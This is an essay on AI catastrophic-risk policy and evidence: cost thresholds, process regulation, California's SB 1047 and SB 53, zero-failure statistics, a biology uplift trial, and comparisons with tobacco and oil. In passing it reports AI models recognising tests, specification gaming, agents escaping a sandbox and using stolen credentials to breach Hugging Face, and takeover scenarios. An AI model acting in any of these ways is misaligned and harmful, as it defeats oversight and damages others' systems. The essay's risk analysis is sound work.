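Governments can often act without settling how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and reduces the expected damage by 1 percent is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. A pause in development that costs $500 billion and halves the expected damage is worth adopting only if the chance is above 10 percent. At least three-quarters of the tournament's AI experts and at least half of the experienced forecasters gave extinction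 alone a probability above 0.1 percent, so on these figures they should accept the reporting rule, though they would still disagree about the pause.

Extinction would be much worse than losing $10 trillion, which lowers both thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any restriction, much as Pascal argued that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. This is a good reason not to rely on the arithmetic alone. The court in the leaded gasoline case avoided a similar problem by refusing to let regulators act on "wild guesses", however bad the imagined harm.

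So an unknown probability can justify holding back expensive restrictions, but it is a poor reason to reject cheap ones.

### Nobody can test it

Marc Andreessen, who cofounded Casado's firm, asked in a 2023 manifesto what the testable hypothesis behind the warnings was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous. He said the usual answer was that nobody could prove a catastrophe would not happen, and he called that position unscientific.

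Andreessen's questions are good. If people treat a model's bad behavior as evidence of danger, and its good behavior as evidence that it is hiding its intentions, no result could reassure them. They should say what evidence would change their minds, and so should companies that call for more research.

His own confidence is no better justified by this standard. He dismisses the danger on the grounds that AI "doesn't have goals" because it is not alive and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will" (Fortune, 2023). But a program does not have to be alive to pursue an objective. In one experiment, developers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle one area, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The result was harmless, but it shows that software can pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

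Researchers can also test narrower claims than "AI might destroy us", such as whether a model helps beginners make a weapon or tries to disable the software that monitors it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" in nearly the opposite sense to Andreessen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero but further research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements soon resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its makers or users, speculative in this sense.

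If Andreessen is right that no evidence could bear on the danger, more research could never change the decision, which would be an argument for ignoring the warnings rather than for waiting. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, research is valuable, but the case for waiting depends on the answer arriving before the harm. Astronomers knew the date of the possible impact seven years ahead, but nobody knows when AI might cause a catastrophe.

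### It is decades away

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation with the same title as the essay, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." He and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations have to redesign their work around it. They also think a company would try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and would therefore discover any dangerous tendency to take orders too literally long before a catastrophe.

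The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that it took attention from more important problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote her in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, but doubt some of the evidence that the claim distracts people in this way. For example, they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and think that ChatGPT probably caused both the talk and the boom. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, but readers can check their reasoning.

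The best reason to wait would be that the danger is far off, if governments could rely on that. If it is 20 years away and effective safeguards take five years to introduce, governments can spend up to 15 years learning more, but if it is three years away, they are already late. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), some experts think dangers such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control are decades away, while others think large-scale harm to society could come within months. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI spreads slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress.

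AI abilities have already improved quickly. In early 2025 most experts agreed that models could not carry out multi-day programming projects on their own. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

More facts about today's models may not settle this dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen in the future and what would cause it, and seldom about current facts. For instance, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about what AI could currently do, but not about how fast it would improve or whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are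 not a fair sample of experts, but the finding suggests that a government waiting for the two sides to agree could wait a very long time.

The argument about slow adoption also does not cover every danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan write that someone who wants to use AI to do harm can skip the slow adoption process that organizations go through. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, even though a bank may take ten years to reorganize itself around AI.

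Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) concluded that AI was not a normal technology. They took him to support "extraordinary" government measures. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They say such measures can be right but need a stronger justification.

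Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make society more resilient now rather than wait, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies fix their software. They also argue that restricting the most advanced models would gain only a few months, because freely available models are so close behind. That is probably a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone. But a few months could be valuable if hospitals used them to fix their software, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that governments have done little to increase resilience.

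### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 coauthors, including Narayanan, published the proposal *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They also set four milestones, such as a classification of the risks and research on how much AI adds to each.

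Casper and colleagues answered in 2025 that the milestones were easy to agree with but so vague that existing reports arguably already met them. A government that promised to act once it reached them could wait indefinitely. They also criticized the proposal for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect.

Their main reply was that the call for more evidence first is a good argument against some rules but not others. They distinguished *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason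 to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

They list 15 goals for such rules. The rules could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. The law could also protect employees who report violations. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the United States only one, a national institute to study AI.

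Developers have reasons not to produce this evidence voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible flaw could later help an opponent in court. A company that follows this advice will have fewer records of danger, whether or not its product is safe. As under the Kehoe rule for leaded gasoline, companies benefit from not investigating the risks. A duty to assess and record those risks removes that benefit.

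The argument fails if nobody uses the evidence. A regulator without the staff to read thousands of pages will learn little from them. Bad tests can also make a dangerous model look safe, so Lofgren's complaint about the state of testing applies to process rules too. Developers should at least have to publish their testing methods, so that others can judge how much a good result means.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that such rules are too burdensome by noting that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. This is a good answer for those developers but not for small ones. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would take 0.02 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 20 percent at one with $10 million.

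Lawmakers can exempt small companies by applying the rules only above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Newsom objected that this misses small but dangerous models. Casper and colleagues accept that these thresholds are crude, but think they may be the only practical option until governments can evaluate the models themselves. They add that applying a process rule to the wrong company usually causes only some needless paperwork. That makes a crude threshold much easier to defend for a reporting rule than for a ban.

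The two kinds of rule also overlap. A law that requires an outside audit before a model is released regulates the process, but it also bans release until the audit is finished. Under one of the 15 goals, courts could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which would gradually create a standard of conduct. Others fear that information from process rules would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Policymakers can misread evidence, but withholding it is unlikely to improve their decisions.

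Their claim is therefore well supported for registration, disclosure and incident reports from large developers. It is weaker for rules that can delay a release, which need some of the same justification as a ban.

### From the veto to new laws

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he would work with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a scientific analysis of where the most advanced models were heading, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had signed the 2024 proposal for evidence-based policy. She and two colleagues led the California report, published in June 2025, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers.

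Bommasani and colleagues counted historical comparisons, simulations and tests that try to provoke bad behavior as evidence, as well as harm already observed. They noted that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They also reported that evidence of several dangers had grown since the veto. Without supporting any particular bill, they recommended "trust but verify", in which developers disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders check their claims, and the law protects whistleblowers.

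They drew part of this advice from the tobacco and oil industries. They saw in the tobacco case the harm of letting companies keep their research to themselves, and in the oil case the value of independent assessment. They added that they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives.

They overstate the case about oil when they describe the companies' internal evidence of global warming as "conclusive". Exxon's 1982 briefing said that there was not yet any unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming. The weaker claim is more accurate and also more useful for thinking about AI, because Exxon's forecasts warranted an independent check well before they were conclusive.

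On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. The new law mostly regulates process, requiring large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It left out some of SB 1047's most disputed requirements, including outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

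Newsom commissioned a study when he vetoed SB 1047, the study took nine months, and SB 53 became law soon afterward. SB 53 might still have missed a danger that SB 1047 would have caught, and the absence of a catastrophe that year does not prove that the delay was safe. But waiting for a commissioned study was much better than calling for more research that nobody had started.

A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and specified that this was not a licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions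 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Forcing a company to withdraw a model is substantive regulation, so it needs stronger evidence than a reporting rule does. The government may have had such evidence. But The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not release information about how the framework works. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether the government had good reason to force the models' withdrawal, or to allow them back 19 days later.

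## What can count as evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened?

Zoe Lofgren objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. She was asking for evidence of harm that had already happened, which is reasonable, because observation has corrected many bad theories. Experiments on rats suggested that saccharin would give people bladder cancer, but it didn't. In 1976, experts feared a flu pandemic that never came. Observation has also corrected comforting theories. Robert Kehoe defended blood lead levels in children about eight times as high as those at which researchers later found lower IQs.

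But people can learn from a harm only if they recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that nobody could learn this way from a catastrophe that ended humanity or permanently ruined its prospects.

### What a clean record can rule out

A record without catastrophes is some evidence of safety, and a simple formula shows how much. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ equal to 5 percent, as for a safety study in which no user comes to harm, gives the highest yearly rate *r* that is compatible with *n* independent years without a catastrophe:

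upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After three years without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its annual probability is 63 percent. After ten years it is 26 percent, and it takes about 300 to bring it below 1 percent. The shortcut 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of years or cases observed, works well for large drug trials but fails for records this short, giving 100 percent after three years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it only for more than 30 cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which reminds surgeons that a series of operations without a death does not mean that deaths will never happen.

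The 63 percent is an upper bound on the risk based only on three quiet years, not an estimate of the danger. Other evidence can matter a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray dye that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. Those results alone give an upper bound of 1.8 percent, or 12 times the known risk of the old dye. But a doctor who expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one could reasonably put its risk at about 0.02 percent after seeing the same results.

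The shorter the record, the more an estimate of the risk depends on what people believed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues calculated that after ten cases without a reaction, standard ways of representing complete ignorance give upper bounds on the risk of a reaction ranging from almost zero to 24 percent. Two people can therefore look at the same few years without an AI catastrophe and honestly disagree about the danger, almost entirely because they started with different beliefs.

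The formula also assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) showed from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They add that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face. AI models improve every few months, so the harmlessness of the 2023 models is weak evidence about the 2026 models.

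### Twenty-four safe flights

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Applied to flights instead of years, the formula gives an upper bound of 12 percent on the chance of losing a crew on each flight, so the record before the accident was consistent with a one in ten chance of disaster at every launch.

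Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* noted that, at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

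The 24 safe flights hardly helped to decide between the engineers' estimate and the managers'. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent, and if the managers were right, it was nearly 100 percent. The managers would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support their estimate from the record alone.

So the useful evidence had to come from other rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or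 ought to be.

The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and lost two crews, about one for every 68 flights. The engineers' estimate was much closer to that rate than the managers'.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Survivors' records cannot include a disaster that no one survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that would have left no one here to count them.

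Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is still evidence of safety. He imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. If she learned that life on Earth had lasted a very long time, she would conclude that eruptions that end all life are rare. Someone on Earth has the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion, even though they could not have observed anything else.

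Thomas's reply is convincing, and the correction is probably small anyway. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the time that intelligent observers need to evolve, their most cautious bound rose by a factor of only about 1.2 in the simplest model. It could rise much more if observers always needed nearly 200,000 years to appear, but the researchers considered that implausible. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because a record of a few years is weak evidence with or without the correction.

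### Theory and simulation

A well-tested theory can justify great confidence about something nobody has seen. The California report's example of a nuclear weapon works because physicists can measure in a laboratory the energy released when atoms split, and calculate from that what a bomb would do.

Theory can also be reassuring. Some people feared that particle colliders might create a black hole or start some other process that would destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) explain in *Extinction of the human species* that cosmic rays collide at much higher energies all the time without destroying it. Even so, published estimates of the risk from one collider ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million.

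We have no equally good theory of AI and no natural equivalent of cosmic rays. The usual argument is that a very capable system whose goals differed from ours might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it. Each step is plausible, which is a good reason to investigate the danger, but the argument is a poor basis for a probability because nobody can calculate how often training will produce such a system.

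Simulations let researchers study conditions that would be too dangerous to create. Exxon's climate models relied on known physics, so they gave useful forecasts decades ahead, and researchers could later compare those forecasts with actual temperatures. NASA used a model to predict how far hot gas would erode the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The model was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the points were twice as high as the curve. Feynman wrote, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" A simulated AI takeover deserves at least as much suspicion, since there are no real takeovers to compare it with.

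### What a model can do and what people can do with it

Developers can test whether a model has an ability that a catastrophe would require, such as the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. These tests are quick and repeatable, but a high score does not show that the model would help a real person cause harm.

Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test in 2025. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with o3 and other leading AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, the participants worked on laboratory tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance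 in Biology*, 2026).

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial around one set of assumptions, and outside experts and skilled forecasters had made predictions for a companion study.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
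| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it succeeded. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

This is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models let almost anyone do advanced biology. Because the trial compared AI with the internet, it also measured what AI adds to existing dangers, which is what Martin Casado and other skeptics want to know. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI got further through most tasks, and 69 percent of them grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,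 with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial also did not test how much AI could help trained biologists, or whether later models could help anyone more. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the results without knowing which participants had used AI.

Developers' own reports from 2026 are more worrying about biology. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a new model as Claude Mythos 5 and as Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. In its report, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new kinds. It describes the judgment about new kinds as "much less clear" than for earlier models, and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who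 already have substantial resources.

These findings do not contradict the trial, which tested older models with beginners. But the later judgment is harder for outsiders to check. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the slightly earlier Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company had to rely more on judgment because the model reached the top of many tests. Those tests can no longer show how much more dangerous a successor is.

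### Bad behavior in tests

Researchers also put models in situations that might lead them to misbehave. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that during testing its Claude Opus 4.6 model had knowingly supported work toward a chemical weapon, but the company still judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be very low, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Both can be true because testers search for situations in which a model fails. Finding one proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

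Good behavior in a test is also weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell tests from real use, even when its output did not mention the difference. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but he expected later models to detect tests more often and mention it less.

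Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI model is dangerous, and a safe model always passes a certain test. If a dangerous model would fail 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model usually recognizes the test and fails only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. In the second case, the pass is still evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

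### Near misses

A near miss can reveal a danger before anyone dies, if people recognize it as a near miss. Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's O-rings on several flights before *Challenger*. On one flight it had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers had not expected any erosion, and nobody understood why it varied, so nobody could be confident it would stop at a third the next time.

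Near misses are useful evidence when they share a cause with the feared disaster, as the damaged seals did. Grey and Segerie report that the public AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They list self-driving car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of private data among AI's existing harms. These are good reasons to regulate cars, hiring and privacy, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

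A closer precedent did not involve AI. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself in ways he had not intended and could not stop, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines. Bommasani and colleagues use the case to show how security flaws can persist after a warning. It also shows that a program can get out of its author's control without being intelligent, though not that an intelligent program would try to.

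### Asking experts

Surveys can draw on knowledge that nobody has written down. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The share depended on the question's wording, which suggests that many respondents did not have firm estimates.

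The survey shows that the fear is common among people who know the technology, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as the view of a few eccentrics. But people can know how to build AI without knowing what others will do with it. In the biology trial, the experts and forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate. They overestimated how many people in each group would succeed, even though they were predicting a result two months away rather than the fate of humanity.

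### "Could not rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 before it knew how dangerous the model was. Its policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use, for example, biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require the stronger protections, but it added them, writing in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for them.

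Under this "cannot rule out" rule, the safeguards stay in place until someone shows that the model is not dangerous enough to need them. The rule still requires some evidence to trigger it, in this case the test results, or it would apply to every model.

The rule makes sense when safeguards do little harm and can be reversed. Anthropic's safeguards included filters that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and security measures against theft of the model. The filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate work, but the company could exempt researchers it had vetted, and said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed they were unnecessary. If a needless filter does 1 unit of harm and a missing one would do 999, the filter is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 percent. Withdrawing the model would have harmed users much more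 and required better evidence.

Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the biology trial, so the alarm may have been a false positive. But the trial did not rule out a moderate benefit, and its results came after Anthropic had decided to add the filters. That decision was reasonable given what Anthropic knew in May.

It is less clear that a company should run such a rule for itself. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its next level of protection by the time it reached the current one. It had not publicly done so when it released Claude Opus 4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. In February 2026 the company adopted a new policy that relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may be wiser when tests are poor, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see whether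 the company has broken its own rule.

### Predictions that could fail

A skeptic can fairly reply that indirect evidence like this could support any fear, because anyone with enough theories, simulations and surveys to choose from can find something alarming. If a trial finds no effect, people can always say that the next model will be more dangerous.

Under the rules of probability, anyone who would worry more after a bad result must worry less after a good one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous and a 20 percent chance that it will fail a test, and would raise the first figure to 30 percent if it failed. That person must lower the figure to 5 percent if the model passes, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Someone who would still say 10 percent after a pass is not treating the test as evidence.

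The best answer to the skeptic is therefore to write down predictions before the results come in, as the forecasters did for the biology trial. People who think current models make biological attacks much easier could predict that, in a new trial, the models would at least double the share of beginners who complete the core tasks. At the success rates of 2025, the trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling. If it found little or no benefit, those who predicted a doubling should worry less about beginners. Skeptics should say beforehand how large a benefit would change their minds.

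Some people think AI models behave well only because they recognize tests. They could predict that models will misbehave more when researchers make the tests harder to recognize. If they don't, good test results deserve more trust.

Predictions about near misses would also help. Feynman argued that if the shuttle's risk was not tiny, flights should soon show troubles and near failures, and they did. People who expect AI to escape human control could predict how many times in the next two years models will be confirmed to have disabled their monitoring or copied themselves without permission outside a test. If the actual number is close to zero while models become much more capable, that should count against their view.

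This does not work for every theory. Someone may believe that AI will behave perfectly, in tests and in use, until it is powerful enough to take over. Until then, this theory predicts the same behavior as the theory that AI is safe, so observing models' behavior cannot support one over the other. Supporters of the takeover theory would have to predict some other difference, perhaps in the model's internal computations, and then look for it.

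## Do AI companies use doubt as tobacco and oil companies did?

In 1954 the cigarette makers told smokers that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning means little by itself. But the heads of several AI companies have given similar warnings elsewhere. No cigarette maker or oil company publicized the dangers of its product in this way while the science was in dispute.

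### The warnings of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. The second was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and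 used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The incident is a much closer near miss than the runaway program of 1988, because AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

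Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a deal that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

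On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

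In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that moves can still hold a company back if somebody else decides when it moves. But Downes is right if each company relies on its own confidence in its own safeguards.

### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks AI companies' warnings about their technology can be sincere and still work as advertising. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), he argues that customers who hear that a technology could end civilization will trust it to handle their work emails. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that protesters who treat AI as one all-powerful agent unintentionally help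 the companies by reinforcing the story that makes the product seem valuable.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), calls such explanations clearly false, and his evidence about dates is strong. Amodei cannot have invented the fear to sell Claude, because he discussed superintelligence destroying humanity in a recorded debate in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017 he was worrying publicly about an arms race between AI developers.

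That answers the charge of insincerity but not Serazio's argument, which does not depend on what the executives believe. It requires that the warnings help sell AI, and there is little evidence either way. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is suspicious of the warnings but acknowledges that AI stocks fell while the executives were making them. Two months later Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering in history. Share prices move for too many reasons for either fact to settle much. A better test would compare customers who had heard the warnings with customers who had not, much as the Tobacco Institute questioned audiences before and after its film.

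A possible sales motive makes the executives' warnings weak evidence. Suppose nine in ten executives who believed in the danger would warn of it, and six in ten who did not would warn anyway to impress investors. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that an executive believed in the danger should raise that to only 60 percent after hearing the warning. Even an executive who believed in the danger might be wrong about it. It makes more sense to set the companies' warnings aside and ask what people with nothing to sell think.

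Alexander points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both campaign about the danger, and Hinton left Google to do so. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried, although he would have as much reason as anyone to raise the alarm if doing so were simply good for business.

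Academics are not always independent, however. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of AI faculty and 97 percent of ethics faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. These ties weaken Alexander's argument less than they seem to. Hiscott worries that industry money makes researchers play down the risks, as it did with tobacco. If she is right, academics without such ties would be more worried than those with them. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups' risk estimates, as Barnes and Bero did with reviews of passive smoking.

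The survey is good evidence that the alarm is more than a corporate invention, but it doesn't show that the worried experts are correct. Ball complains, with some reason, that interviewers assume the people who build AI know best whether it will kill everyone.

### Present harms and future ones

Other critics think AI companies talk about extinction to keep attention off the damage AI already does. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts this with the plan cigarette makers adopted at the Plaza Hotel in 1953. He writes that the cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI companies flood the debate with possible future harm. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. European politicians were then preparing a law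 on problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Within months, the president of the European Commission was talking about extinction.

The timing is suggestive, but ChatGPT's release only a few months earlier could explain both the executives' alarm and the politicians'. The next year, the European Union also adopted its AI Act, which has rules on present uses such as hiring. Lennard makes the more careful claim that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing known harms. That is probably true, but a convenient belief can still be sincere and even correct.

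The critics have a stronger case when one company stresses future danger and asks for leniency today. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI argued that AI of roughly today's ability should spread everywhere with "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and treated superintelligence as a separate problem. A person can honestly hold both views, since a small model may be harmless and a much larger one dangerous. But then the company should defend today's products with evidence about those products, which its concern about superintelligence does not provide.

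Kayser-Bril also reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addicting people. This is the traditional more-research defense. However, the case was about social media, and Meta and YouTube are not the companies that warn most loudly about extinction.

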